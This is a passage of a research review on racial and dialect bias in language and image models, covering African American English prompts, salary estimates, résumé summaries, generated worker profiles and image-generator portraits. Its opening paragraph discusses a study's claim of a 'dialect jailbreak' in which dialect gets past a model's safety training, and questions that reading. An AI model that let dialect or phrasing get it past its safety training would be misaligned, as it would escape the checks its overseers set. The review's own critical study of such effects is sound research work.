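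Haq and Saldías call the effect a "dialect jailbreak", meaning that dialect gets past the model's safety training. Their counts don't support that description for AAE. Gemma evaded the task 630 times with the stated Black profile and 116 times with the AAE instruction, but only 95 times with a standard English instruction and no profile, so the drop came from leaving out the profile. Singaporean English, with 16 evasions, fits their account better.

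The answers to AAE prompts were also slightly more negative in tone, which isn't always worse for the user. For a former congressman convicted of corruption, answers to the stated Black profile mentioned legal trouble only vaguely, while answers to the AAE prompt gave the conviction and the prison term. The AAE condition used a single invented instruction that opens "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", so its results may reflect how the models handle a caricature.

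The wording of a job advertisement can affect how much a candidate's stated race matters. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) had six small models rate how well jobs suited candidates whose race was stated in the prompt. Advertisements that asked for "seamless cultural fit" and similar qualities lowered the scores of non-White candidates. The gaps came mainly from the explicit racial label, but the wording of the advertisement triggered them.

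### Pushing AAE towards standard English

Dialect can also affect the service a model provides when it isn't judging anyone. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) tested whether models would continue AAE text in the same dialect. The researchers had a model translate 17,479 AAE tweets into standard English. They split each tweet and its translation into a beginning and an ending, then asked six open models, with 14 to 70 billion parameters, which ending better followed the beginning. After "But I ain't doing no dishes", five of the six preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room".

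Across the dataset, most models preferred the standard English ending even when the beginning was in AAE. Phi-4 did so 59.9% of the time. Gemma 3 instead chose the AAE ending in 63.4% of cases, and a DeepSeek model chose the two about equally often. When the researchers measured the probability of each ending instead of asking for a choice, all six models gave the standard English ending a higher probability after either dialect. The preference was strongest where the AAE used double negatives such as "ain't nobody".

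The phrase "silently correct" slightly overstates this evidence. The experiment measured which ending a model prefers and didn't involve rewriting any user's text. The standard English endings also came from a language model, and machine-written text tends to be highly predictable to other models. Some of the preference may therefore be for polished text over tweets with irregular spelling. Even so, a writing assistant with this preference would probably drift away from its user's dialect, and the paper cites research in which Black users found such corrections hurtful.

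The same models labelled tweets as positive, neutral or negative, and 15% to 53% of the pairs got different labels in the two dialects. The models with the highest rates often changed their label even between two AAE versions of the same tweet. Among tweets whose two AAE versions got the same label, 13% to 48% got a different label in standard English.

To correct this, the researchers tried activation editing, which changes a model's internal numerical state while it runs. They averaged the difference between the model's states after African American English (AAE) and after standard English, then added it at the four layers that seemed to matter most. This raised the rate at which models chose an AAE ending for an AAE beginning by 18 to 24 percentage points, while further training raised it by 6 to 12 points. Choices after standard English barely changed.

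That is a real improvement, but the models still chose standard English after AAE in roughly a third to a half of cases, and at least 14% of the tweet pairs still got different sentiment labels. Three native AAE speakers on the research team also compared 200 pairs of generated continuations without knowing which came from the edited model. They judged the edited model's continuation a better match for the dialect 73% of the time and the original's 10% of the time.

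### What a clean name audit leaves untested

In a name audit, both applications usually contain the same formal standard English, so finding no difference in treatment doesn't show how the model would treat an applicant whose own writing carries signs of race. Tonneau and colleagues' results are a reason not to assume it would treat that applicant equally.

How much dialect bias affects job applicants depends on what text the employer's software processes. Many AAE speakers write their résumés in standard English, so those résumés contain little dialect. The risk is greater with interview transcripts, messages to a recruiting chatbot or social media posts. None of these experiments put AAE into complete job applications and counted who advanced, so their results can't be compared directly with the callback gaps for names. The tweet ratings don't measure such a gap, because a real application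 would also contain qualifications.

### Dialect, class and register

Tweets in AAE differ from their translations in more than dialect. In one pair from Kondapally and colleagues' data, the AAE version drops a verb, as the dialect's grammar allows, but it also lacks punctuation and has "nite nite" where the translation has "Night night". A model rated both versions 3 out of 5 for intelligence, but it rated the AAE version 5 for incoherence and the translation 2. Some of that difference may be due to casual spelling, which people of every race use online.

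Hofmann and colleagues tried to separate these influences, but only with GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5. They measured stereotype strength, which is a text's average association with the 1933 stereotypes minus its average association with the other adjectives.

| Text compared with standard English | Stereotype strength |
|---|---|
| AAE tweets | 0.097 |
| Standard English tweets with random errors | 0.048 |
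| Stories translated into AAE | 0.029 |
| Stories translated into Appalachian English | 0.015 |
| Stories translated into Indian English | 0.006 (not significant) |

A strength of 0.097 means that AAE raised the probability of the stereotyped adjectives about 10% more than that of the others. Random errors had half as much effect, so a general reaction to irregular text could explain a good part of the result. Appalachian English, which attracts similar stereotypes about intelligence, also had about half the effect of AAE on the same stories. These figures are averages, and in RoBERTa, Indian English had nearly as strong an effect as AAE.

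Tests of single features are better evidence that something about AAE itself matters. "She be drinking" evoked the stereotypes more than "she's usually drinking", though neither phrase has odd spelling. An invented error, "he am going", had no such effect. "Finna", an AAE word for "about to", had twice the effect of "fixin to", its counterpart in Southern dialects generally. A simple dislike of mistakes would not easily produce this pattern.

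Nobody has repeated these controls on current models, but Tonneau and colleagues' results suggest that someone should. Translating the prompts into AAE lowered their reading level, and reading level predicted the answers in all nine combinations of model and topic, even after controlling for race. A more decisive experiment would compare AAE with equally casual writing by working-class White speakers, and would include formal AAE as well as tweets. The current evidence supports a penalty for AAE as people write it online, but does not show precisely how much of that penalty comes from race, class or informality.

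## Summaries, pay estimates and recommendations written by models

A model that advances Black and White applicants at the same rate can still describe them differently. Employers can use models to summarize résumés, suggest salaries and draft notes to hiring managers, and whoever reads that text may never open the original application. If a model writes that one applicant led a team and that another with the same record helped the team, an audit of yes-or-no hiring decisions will not detect the difference.

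Text written by one model is sometimes passed to another, and wording can change a model's scores a lot. In Kitahara and Yamaguchi's tests, for example, exclusionary job advertisements cut the average score from 8.45 to 6.25 for Black candidates and from 7.16 to 6.16 for White candidates.

Even a small gap between suggested salaries can do lasting harm. Suppose an employer follows a model's suggestions and offers one new hire $80,000 and an equally qualified one $81,200, which is 1.5% more. If both get raises of 3% a year, the first will have earned about $13,800 less after ten years.

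### Salary estimates

Keita and colleagues took 2,484 anonymous résumés from a public collection and made twelve versions of each, one for a man and one for a woman from each of six groups: Arab, Asian, Black, Hispanic, Native American and White. Work history, education and skills stayed the same. They gave every version to five models in two roles, as an ordinary recruiter and as a senior hiring expert with fairness training. In each role, a model received five separate requests per version: three for a salary, with slightly different instructions, one for ten suitable jobs, and one for a short recommendation, which the researchers call a rationale. The design therefore called for 2,484 × 12 × 5 × 2 × 5 = 1,490,400 requests.

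Every model estimated higher average salaries for men in both roles, while differences by race were less consistent. For each model and role, the researchers compared every pair of groups, separately for men and women, making 30 comparisons. When the recruiter's instruction was to consider the entire profile, 19 of the 30 were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o-mini, 16 for DeepSeek-V3, five for Mistral 7B and none for Llama 3.1 8B.

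The table shows how much more pay, in dollars a year, the models suggested for the Black version of a résumé than for the White version. An asterisk marks a significant difference.

| Model | Recruiter, men | Recruiter, women | Senior expert, men | Senior expert, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | +358 | +508* | +378 | +621* |
| GPT-4o-mini | +156 | −91 | +638* | +173 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +1,271* | +843* | +1,692* | +1,520* |
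| Llama 3.1 8B | +119 | +439 | – | – |
| Mistral 7B | +1,800* | −210 | +1,203 | +550 |

All eight significant differences favour the Black version, by roughly 0.7% to 2% of the model's average salary. Most of the later models that Gao and colleagues audited also showed a small advantage for Black names. GPT-3.5 is puzzling because it favoured White names for interviews in their audit.

The table leaves out Llama's results as a senior expert, where the Black versions appear to be ahead by $17,943 for men and $19,491 for women. Keita and colleagues attribute this difference to how they produced the outputs, not to race. They generated the White and Native American versions in a separate run, where the median salary was $66,200, compared with $108,000 for the other four groups.

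### Why the salary gaps may not be about race

Each version also ended with a few lines about the applicant's affiliations, which differed by group. The Black version listed the National Society of Black Engineers or local Black professional groups, programmes linked to historically Black colleges, and volunteering in science and technology. The White version listed a university alumni network, local mentoring and education at "majority-population institutions". The Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions each added a language.

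Real applicants reveal their background this way, so the design is realistic, but it mixes race with qualifications. An engineering society is a professional credential, and a recruiter might reasonably pay more for fluent Spanish. Nobody can tell from these data whether a model added $1,271 because the applicant seemed Black or more active in the profession. Giving the Black-named applicant the White version's affiliations, and vice versa, would separate these explanations, but each group had only one set of affiliations.

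The researchers also asked four of the models to guess an applicant's group from the full profile. The models were right for 98.5% of the Black versions and 7.7% of the White ones. For most White versions, they answered that the group couldn't be determined. Given only the honorific and name, they identified 45.8% of the Black versions, so the affiliations probably supplied much of the information about race.

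The White and Native American versions had the lowest average salaries, and the models also identified these two groups least often. Any clear sign of belonging to a minority, or the extra activities that came with it, may therefore have raised salaries more than membership of a particular group did.

Another salary instruction was to use "the name only", although the prompt still included the full profile. In the recruiter role, the number of significant racial differences across the five models rose from 57 to 93 out of 150. Mistral's count rose from 5 to 24. Telling a model which information to use evidently doesn't have the same effect as removing the rest, and this instruction would be a poor choice for an employer who wanted race to have less influence.

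These numbers are also a poor guide to current systems. All five models date from 2024 or earlier, two of them are small, and OpenAI has retired GPT-3.5.

### Job suggestions and rationales

A model could steer equally qualified people towards different work without rejecting anyone. Keita and colleagues collected the data to test this, but the job-list comparisons they published are between men and women of the same group, so they don't show whether the models steered Black and White applicants differently.

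Any such test would have to allow for chance. When the researchers sent GPT-4o-mini the same request twice, the two lists of five top jobs had an average overlap of 0.517 (shared titles divided by distinct titles across both lists), or about three or four shared titles out of five. Two versions that differ by race could therefore receive noticeably different lists even if race had no influence.

In the rationales, the researchers counted adjectives that suggest agency, such as "assertive", or warmth, such as "caring". They made 130 comparisons between racial groups in the senior-expert role, and 48 were significant. Of those, 27 fitted a stereotype and 21 contradicted one. When the researchers repeated the tests with two alternative ways of counting, 30 differences were significant every time. Thirteen of these fitted a stereotype and 17 contradicted one.

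This is weak evidence for a racial stereotype in the writing, though it doesn't show that race has no effect. "Strong" made up about two-thirds of the agency adjectives, so the measure depends heavily on one word. Counting adjectives would also miss differences in the actions attributed to applicants.

### Facts and evaluation in résumé summaries

Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Tails*, looked for that kind of difference. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from standard US government descriptions of job tasks and matched them with real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, one male and one female from each of four groups: White, Black, Hispanic and Asian. Four models wrote 982,656 summaries in total.

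The instructions told the model to write four-sentence summaries without mentioning the applicant's name. The first three sentences could only report tasks from the résumé, and the fourth had to explain how the applicant's experience suited the job. This split let the researchers examine the facts and the evaluation separately.

On average, the summaries hardly differed between names. The largest gap in length was less than one word, and the largest gap in tone was about 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences were mostly faithful to the résumé. An automatic fact-checker gave lower ratings to some of the third sentences, especially GPT-4o-mini's, but one of the researchers read 50 sentences it had flagged and judged 40 to be fair paraphrases.

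The larger differences were in the evaluative sentence. For the same chief executive application, Llama wrote that the applicant had "the ability to direct staff, collaborate with the board" under an Asian woman's name, and "staff management, organizational development, and fiscal accountability" under a Black man's name. A classifier that scores how much a text presents somebody as taking charge rated the first sentence 0.08 out of 1 and the second 0.90. Most readers would probably see a much smaller difference, so the classifier's scores need support from other evidence.

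The researchers requested each summary twice under the same name to allow for ordinary variation. For each model, they set a threshold that only about 5% of these pairs exceeded, then checked how often pairs with different names exceeded it. For the most affected pair of name groups, the rate was 1.93 times as high in Gemma 2, 1.76 times in Llama 3.1 8B and 1.51 times in Qwen2.5, but only 1.06 times in GPT-4o-mini.

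In the three open models, changing the name made a large change in wording more likely, but it's less clear that race was the reason. The repeated requests were identical, with randomness switched off as far as possible, so almost any edit to the prompt might have produced more variation. The study didn't compare two names of the same race and gender. The wording usually differed less between applicants of the same race than between applicants of different races, but same-race pairs also shared a surname, such as Washington for both Black applicants, so less of the prompt had changed.

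### What averages hide

The average gap can be near zero even when two versions of the same application get different results in many cases, as with GPT-oss-120b's interview decisions.

To test whether the differences in wording mattered, Nghiem and colleagues had two models act as hiring managers and score applicants' fit from 1 to 10 after reading the résumé with its name, the evaluative sentence alone, or the whole summary. When GPT-4o-mini read the résumés, average scores ranged from 5.50 for White men to 5.66 for Black and Hispanic women. When it read Gemma's summaries of them, every group averaged between 6.95 and 6.97, so hiding the names almost eliminated the average racial gap.

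The researchers also measured how often a cut-off would separate two versions of the same application. If k of the eight versions pass, the share of pairs with different outcomes is:

share of pairs split = k × (8 − k) ÷ 28

If six of the eight pass, 12 of the 28 possible pairs (43%) are split. If all eight pass, no pairs are split. The table gives results for Gemma's summaries, with GPT-4o-mini's scores first and Gemma's second.

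| Text scored | Cases where the eight scores span 2 points or more | Pairs split by a cut-off of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Résumé | 5.4% / 8.1% | 5.6% / 2.9% |
| Evaluative sentence alone | 14.0% / 20.6% | 8.8% / 10.2% |
| Whole summary | 5.9% / 8.3% | 4.4% / 4.4% |

Scores were much less stable when the managers read only the evaluative sentence. An employer is more likely to use the whole summary, and scores based on it were about as stable as those based on the résumé. The exception was the tenth of cases in which Gemma's evaluative sentences varied most in agency. In that group, GPT-4o-mini's scores for the whole summary spanned at least two points in 15.2% of cases, compared with 7.2% for the résumé.

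Of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in wording, 72% to 88% also showed one when the request was repeated with the same name. Nghiem and colleagues suggest that employers could repeat each request and send unstable cases to a person, without recording anyone's race. That is sensible, but their percentages come from repeating the request under all eight names. An employer has only one name per applicant, so a single repeat would probably catch fewer cases.

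### How spread becomes unequal selection

Unstable scores can also produce a gap between groups if they affect one group more. In this invented example, two groups have 1,000 applicants each and are equally qualified. Their true scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 70 and a standard deviation of 10. A model scores Group A accurately. For Group B, its summaries add random errors that average zero but have a standard deviation of about 6.6, so the spread of the group's scores becomes:

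√(10² + 6.6²) ≈ 12

Both groups still average 70, so an audit of average scores would show no difference between them. The employer then shortlists the top 10% of all 2,000 applicants. The cut-off is about 84.1, which is 1.41 standard deviations above the mean for Group A but only 1.17 for Group B.

| Employer keeps | Group A selected | Group B selected |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 80 | 120 |
| Top 50% | 500 | 500 |
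| Top 90% | 920 | 880 |

A spread 20% wider gives Group B 50% more places on the short list. If the employer instead rejects only the bottom tenth, Group B loses 120 people and Group A loses 80, so the cut-off determines which group does better.

Group B does better overall on the short list, but some of its best applicants are still left off. An applicant with a true score of 86 is certain to get through if they are in Group A, but has about a 39% chance of falling below the cut-off if they are in Group B, in which case a less qualified applicant may take their place.

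Nghiem and colleagues did not find a group in Group B's position. Pairs with Hispanic or Asian names were often among the most unstable, but no group consistently scored highest or lowest. Their results suggest arbitrary treatment of individuals more than a racial gap in selection. An auditor should still compare the spread of scores and the selection rates at the employer's actual cut-off, because average scores can't rule out either problem.

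### Letters, reviews and negotiation advice

There is little evidence on race for other kinds of workplace writing. The studies of model-written reference letters that Keita and colleagues and Nghiem and colleagues cite are about gender. One, by Yixin Wan and colleagues (2023), found that models described women and men differently, much as human letter writers do. The same pattern may not hold for race, since race and gender affected the salary estimates very differently. Neither Keita and colleagues nor Nghiem and colleagues give a figure for performance reviews.

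Keita and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Aleksandra Sorokovikova and colleagues that compared bias across three tasks. Bias was most pronounced in salary negotiation advice and negligible in answers to benchmark questions, but Keita and colleagues don't report a separate result for race. The experiment by Tonneau and colleagues is more direct, because some of its imaginary users asked what salary to request. Across its topics, dialect often changed the answers when names didn't, so a test of salary advice that used only names could miss a gap.

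## Race in generated portraits of workers

Most of the tests so far put a sign of race into the prompt and looked for a change in the answer. Researchers can also leave race out of the prompt. They request many portraits of a nurse or a lawyer, record the race of the person in each one, and compare the totals with labour statistics.

### Worker profiles from language models

Van der Linden and colleagues gave GPT-4, Gemini 2.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Mistral-medium the same short instruction, to generate a profile for a given occupation in the United States. The model had to fill in seven fields: name, age, gender, ethnicity, salary, motivations and biography. Each request went out separately, so a model couldn't balance one profile against the last, and nothing in the prompt asked for diversity. The plan was 10,000 profiles per occupation from each model, but only 1,000 from DeepSeek. (That comes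 to about 1.27 million, less than the 1.5 million the paper reports, though still plenty for each occupation.)

Averaged over the 41 occupations and four models, the White share of the profiles was 31 percentage points below the official share, and the Black share was 9 points below. The Hispanic share was 17 points too high and the Asian share 12. Relative to their official share, Black workers were underrepresented far more than White workers, since they make up only about 11% of the workforce in a typical occupation.

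The errors are much larger for some individual occupations. All four models raised the Hispanic share of housekeepers by roughly 48 points, to nearly 100%. Mistral's profiles of biologists overstated the Asian share by 87 points and understated the White share by 84, so an occupation that is at least 84% White in reality was shown as at least 87% Asian. DeepSeek overstated the Asian share of librarians by 82 points.

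### Shift and exaggeration

To separate shift from exaggeration, van der Linden and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to each group's real and generated shares, because a share can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. At the median occupation for a group, the curve gives:

generated share = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−α)

Here α is the curve's height. For Black workers, α is −5.81, which gives a share of 0.3%. The first two columns of figures below are calculated from the paper's coefficients in the same way. A slope above 1 means exaggeration.

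| Group | Real share, median occupation | Generated share | Shift (points) | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 78.6% | 46.5% | −32.1 | 2.13 |
| Hispanic | 18.3% | 27.7% | +9.4 | 1.43 |
| Black | 11.1% | 0.3% | −10.8 | 0.11 |
| Asian | 4.4% | 7.8% | +3.4 | 3.10 |

The models generate too few White workers overall, but exaggerate how much the White share varies between occupations. For Black workers, the slope is close to zero, so their generated share hardly rises in occupations where many Black people work. The researchers point out that this slope means the group has almost disappeared, although a slope below 1 would normally count as a reduction in stereotyping. The exceptions are a few stereotyped jobs, such as security guard and bus driver in GPT-4's profiles. The method gives such outliers less weight, but even when every occupation counts fully, the generated Black share at the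 median is only 0.04% to 2.2%, depending on the model.

The surplus of Asian workers is less widespread than the 12-point average suggests. At the median occupation, the Asian share of the workers that GPT-4, Mistral and DeepSeek produced was 3 to 4 points below the share in the real workforce. The average is high because Gemini was 12.6 points over and because models sometimes filled an occupation, such as biologist, almost entirely with Asian people.

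### Repeating one type

A model can also get a group's share wrong by repeatedly producing the same kind of person. In the median occupation, DeepSeek assigned 97% of its profiles to a single racial group, compared with 86% for Mistral, 79% for GPT-4 and 62% for Gemini. As with the lawyer in the temperature example, a model that repeatedly generates the most likely description turns a slight tendency toward one group into nearly uniform results.

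Van der Linden and colleagues measure the spread with Shannon entropy:

entropy = −sum of (each group's share × log₂ of that share)

The racial diversity score is 0 when everyone belongs to one group and 2 when four groups have equal shares. The real workforce averages about 1.31. Gemini comes close at 1.26, while DeepSeek, Mistral and GPT-4 average between 0.62 and 0.83.

Gemini's profiles had a realistic spread across racial groups, but they were still inaccurate. Entropy measures spread but ignores which group has which share, so a workforce that is 70% White and 10% Asian scores the same as one that is 70% Asian and 10% White. At the median occupation, Gemini's White share was 44.3 percentage points too low, the worst of the four models, compared with 17.7 points for DeepSeek. The two measures therefore rank Gemini and DeepSeek in opposite order. Gemini also portrayed workers in some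 jobs as almost all from one group, making 99.9% of its housekeepers and 96% of its cooks Hispanic.

### What this says about inheritance

Part of the White shortfall comes from overlap in the official categories, which count a cook who is both Hispanic and White twice. The official shares for cooks therefore add up to about 133%. The models could also give a person several labels, but did so in fewer than 1% of profiles. If a model reproduced the real mix of cooks perfectly but labeled everyone in the overlap only as Hispanic, its White share could be up to 33 points too low without any bias.

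Across all occupations, the four average gaps add up to −11 points instead of zero. Double counting therefore probably accounts for about a third of the 31-point White gap. It explains little of the Black shortfall and none of the Hispanic or Asian surplus.

The remaining 20 points or so still rule out the simplest form of inheritance, in which a model reproduces the workforce as it is. The model could still have inherited the difference from text, because writers choose when to mention ethnicity. Suppose 80 of every 100 people in a corpus are White, and writers state the ethnicity of 2% of the White people and 20% of the others. Only 29% of the people with a stated ethnicity would then be White (1.6 out of 5.6). A prompt with an ethnicity field may steer a model towards the passages that state ethnicity.

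This can't fully explain the results, since writers also mention when people are Black, yet Black workers nearly vanished. Surnames may help explain why. If a model fills in the fields in the order listed, it picks a name before an ethnicity. A surname like Garcia or Chen then nearly determines the ethnicity, while many Black Americans share surnames with White Americans. A model that varies its characters through surnames could easily end up with many Hispanic and Asian people and few Black ones. Both explanations are guesses that the experiment didn't test.

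Van der Linden and colleagues take the similarity between models as a sign of shared causes. The models are most alike for Black workers, whose shortfall at the median occupation was between 10.6 and 11.1 points in all four. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the real share is only 11.1% and the shortfall could not have been larger than that. The models may also be similar because the companies use similar post-training or because all four received the same prompt.

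Post-training must have some effect, because Gemini behaves so differently from the other models. The researchers link its wider racial spread to diversity-oriented tuning, although the Google statement they cite concerns image generation. A stronger clue is that Gemini made 85% of its software developers women, compared with 20% in the workforce, which it is unlikely to have learned from ordinary web text. Most plausibly, models learn associations such as the one between housekeepers and Hispanic people from the training corpus, and post-training changes how varied their choices are and how often they depart from a White default. Running the same prompt on base and post-trained versions of one model would test this.

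Two other studies suggest caution. *LLM-as-a-Demographic* (2026) found that the judgements of both base and post-trained models usually agreed more with those of White annotators than with those of Black annotators. The average gap was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for post-trained ones. So a model may produce few White characters while its judgements remain closer to those of White annotators. In *The Personality Trap* (2026), models generated people to fit the answers to a personality test, with no occupation given. Most of the people were White, except in the set from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was 35% Asian. A shortage of White people evidently depends on the model and the request.

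### Image generators

Some of the newest image generators produce mostly White people when the prompt doesn't mention race. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (Balestri, 2026) tested the versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 available in late January 2026. The prompts asked for a photorealistic picture of "a person", "a human being", "an individual" or "someone". Each model generated 400 pictures per prompt, for 3,200 in all, and face-analysis software classified 96.4% of the people as White. The software found no Black or Asian people in Gemini's 1,600 pictures, and 38 Black people and six Asian people in GPT Image's.

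The prompts named neither an occupation nor a country, so there is no obvious workforce to compare the pictures with. But 96% is too high for the United States, let alone the world. Open image models also seem to default to an American setting when the prompt names no country. *Exposing Blindspots* (2025) compared pictures of chefs, farmers, houses and other subjects from five such models. Pictures from prompts with no country were most similar to those for the United States, with a score of 0.892, the highest for any pair in the comparison.

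Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, did use occupations, along with places and surnames. US courts and agencies have long accepted such proxies as signs of possible discrimination, and each one has census data on race. The researchers wrote 50 prompts of each kind, such as "A person from Baltimore", and had three models draw each prompt 100 times. They then calculated how far each set of pictures was from the census:

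distance = ½ × sum of |generated share − real share|

If a real group is 60% White, 20% Hispanic, 15% Black and 5% Asian, and the pictures are 80% White, 10% Hispanic, 5% Black and 5% Asian, the distance is ½ × (20 + 10 + 10 + 0) = 20%, or 0.20. A fifth of the pictures would have to show someone of a different race or ethnicity to match the real group. For occupations, the average distance was 0.313 for Google's Imagen 4 Fast, 0.330 for Flux Schnell and 0.420 for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Chance alone doesn't explain these distances, since even a perfect model would score only around 0.06 with 100 pictures per prompt.

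All three models drew too few Black people. Imagen was the most extreme, with 172 Black people in 15,000 pictures, or 1.1%. It drew Black people below their census share for every prompt where that share was above 5%. Imagen and Flux drew too many White people, while Stable Diffusion drew too few and often drew Asian people instead, for example as chief executives and actors.

Mucher and colleagues chose occupations, places and surnames in which a particular racial group is unusually common. A model that always draws White people has more chances to be wrong on these than on a random sample of jobs, so the distances don't represent typical requests.

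The other 2026 comparison, *Newer Is Not Fairer* (Gupta and Brown, 2026), covers four generations of Stable Diffusion. It uses 8,000 generated pictures of 20 occupations and mainly studies gender, but it also reports race. The share of workers shown as White rose from 56.7% in version 1.5 to 62.0% in version 3 Medium. Judges were shown as White most often (68.8%) and social workers least often (46.8%).

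Gupta and Brown didn't compare these racial shares with the workforce, and it's not clear that the portraits are too White. In the typical occupation in van der Linden and colleagues' data, the official White share is 78.6%, although that includes many Hispanic people whom the image software might classify separately as Latino. But the rise of about five points suggests newer versions aren't automatically more diverse.

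In an earlier study, *AI-generated faces influence gender stereotypes and racial homogenization*, AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki (2024) got a very different result from one of the same models, Stable Diffusion XL. They gave it the prompt "a photo of a person" 10,000 times, and 47% of the people it generated were White and 33% were Black. In a sample of faces from LAION-5B, 63% were White. The generated portraits therefore didn't simply reproduce the racial mix of that sample, although the sample covered only certain high-resolution pictures.

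| Model | Request | White | Black | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | A person, in four wordings | 95.9% | 0% | Balestri |
| GPT Image 1.5 | A person, in four wordings | 96.9% | 2.4% | Balestri |
| Stable Diffusion XL | A person | 47% | 33% | AlDahoul and colleagues |
| Stable Diffusion, four versions | 20 occupations | 59.1% | 9.7% | Gupta and Brown |

The overall share also hides differences between prompts. When AlDahoul and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion XL for images of people in 25 occupations, White was the most common race in 21 of them, but cleaners and security guards were mostly Black. Most of the people it generated for "criminal" and "poor" were also Black, and none of the 10,000 for "terrorist" were White.

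### Why text and pictures can err in opposite directions

Google's models show the contrast between text and images most clearly. Gemini 2.5 wrote profiles with far too few White workers, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image drew almost only White workers. The text prompts asked for American workers and the image prompts for any person, but the results lean in opposite directions, so the medium may well matter.

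Writers can leave out a person's race, but a photograph of a face shows it. If writers and captioners mention race mostly when a person isn't White, that habit would raise the share of minorities when a language model has to state an ethnicity, and the share of White people when an image prompt names no race.

Developers' choices could also produce the split. A language model can easily vary a one-word label, and post-training may reward it for doing so. For pictures, developers have sometimes added hidden requests for diversity to users' prompts, so the result depends on whether that step is switched on. Two years after Gemini produced pictures of Nazi soldiers of colour, a newer Google generator drew no recognisably Black people in 1,600 attempts, so the company's default has changed.

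The medium can't explain everything, because Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo generated too few White people and most of the language models in *The Personality Trap* generated mostly White ones. The shortage of Black people is more consistent, appearing in all four of van der Linden and colleagues' language models and all three of Mucher and colleagues' image models. To isolate the effect of the medium, researchers could use one company's models to generate a written profile and a portrait of the same American worker, then apply the same racial categories to both.

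### How the people look

Image models can give some racial groups less varied faces than others, which counting how often each group appears doesn't measure. Mucher and colleagues used software that turns each face into a list of numbers, then compared the lists to measure how similar the faces were. In all three models, Black faces resembled one another more than faces in the other groups did. AlDahoul and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion XL's White faces were the most varied and its Middle Eastern faces the least. Nearly all its Middle Eastern men had beards and traditional clothes.

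In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) examined attractiveness in pictures from 27 generators. The prompts named a race or nationality, a sex and an occupation, but never mentioned looks. Three automatic scoring tools differed on which group was the most attractive, but all three gave Black, Ethiopian and Nigerian faces the lowest scores.

The researchers also ran the tools on photographs of real people, because the tools might score White faces higher in any picture. The two tools built to rate attractiveness scored White faces 0.23 and 0.38 standard deviations above Black faces in the photographs, but 0.61 and 0.74 above them in the generated pictures. A constant bias toward White faces in the tools can't explain that increase. The scores correlate only moderately with people's judgments of attractiveness (0.48 and 0.61), so they don't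 establish how large the gap would look to people.

### Problems with measuring race

Written profiles state a person's ethnicity, but in a picture it must be guessed. Mucher and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label ethnicity and checked 300 pictures by hand. Two people's labels agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.786 and with Gemini's at an average of 0.715. Agreement was only 0.463 for the Hispanic category, and Gemini often chose Hispanic where the people chose White. Imagen and Flux may therefore over-represent White people by more than the study reports, and Stable Diffusion may under-represent them by less.

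Human raters can agree much less than that. In *Beyond the stereotypes*, an earlier study of generated anaesthesiologists, their agreement ranged from 0.13 to 0.87, depending on the model and the type of anaesthesiologist.

Balestri didn't check the racial labels against human judgement, and the study's skin-tone measurements give some reason to doubt them. For the prompt "a person", 71% of Gemini's faces fell into the third or a darker type on the six-step Fitzpatrick scale. Yet the software labelled only 65 of all 1,600 Gemini pictures as anything other than White. Even if all 65 came from that prompt, more than half of its 400 pictures would show someone with a medium or darker skin tone whom the software labelled White. Such a person can be White, and makeup or warm lighting may have darkened the measured tone, but some of the faces were probably too ambiguous for a simple label of "White".

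Another weakness is that Van der Linden and colleagues used only one prompt wording. Some of the model versions they tested are no longer available, so nobody can rerun those with a different wording. In Balestri's pictures, race barely changed across the four prompt wordings, but gender varied. GPT Image drew men 99% of the time for "a human being" and 28% of the time for "someone", although most users would treat the two phrases as equivalent.

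Researchers also have to decide what racial mix the portraits should have. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), a survey of such audits, finds that some of them aim for equal shares without giving a good reason. In *BAFIS*, Klassert, Ulges and Fu (2026) compared the output of five image models with German employment statistics and found that standard bias measures agreed only partly with users' ratings.

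### Effects on people who see the pictures

The best direct evidence on beliefs about race comes from a preregistered experiment by AlDahoul and colleagues. American participants looked at six generated pictures of chefs, dietitians or journalists and estimated what percentage of people in that job in the United States are White. Some saw six White people, and others saw one person from each of six racial groups. Another 135 people gave an estimate without seeing any pictures.

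The mixed pictures lowered the estimates, but the all-White pictures had no significant effect. The paper's summary says that non-inclusive pictures increase racial and gender bias, which is a stronger claim than this test of racial bias supports. Perhaps people already expected these jobs to be mostly White, so they learned nothing new from six more White faces. The researchers count a lower estimate as less bias, but they measured whether the estimates changed, not whether they became more accurate.

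Stereotyped pictures changed beliefs in two related tests. People who saw pictures of six bearded Middle Eastern men gave higher estimates of how many Middle Eastern men have beards, and more varied pictures lowered the estimates. The results for women's head coverings were similar. Falsely telling participants that an artist had made the AI-generated pictures made no significant difference. Participants answered right after looking at the pictures, so the tests don't show whether the effect fades within a day or builds up over months of exposure.

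Repetition seems to matter in other tasks. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) had people judge whether groups of faces looked more sad or more happy. People called 53% of the groups sad, though only half were. A model trained on those answers called 65% sad. New participants called 50% sad before seeing the model's answers, 56% on average while seeing them, and 61% by the end. Seeing other people's answers had no such effect.

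Glickman and Sharot report that people became more biased after seeing Stable Diffusion's pictures of financial managers, 85% of whom were White men. Because the pictures combined race and gender, the result can't be attributed to race alone.

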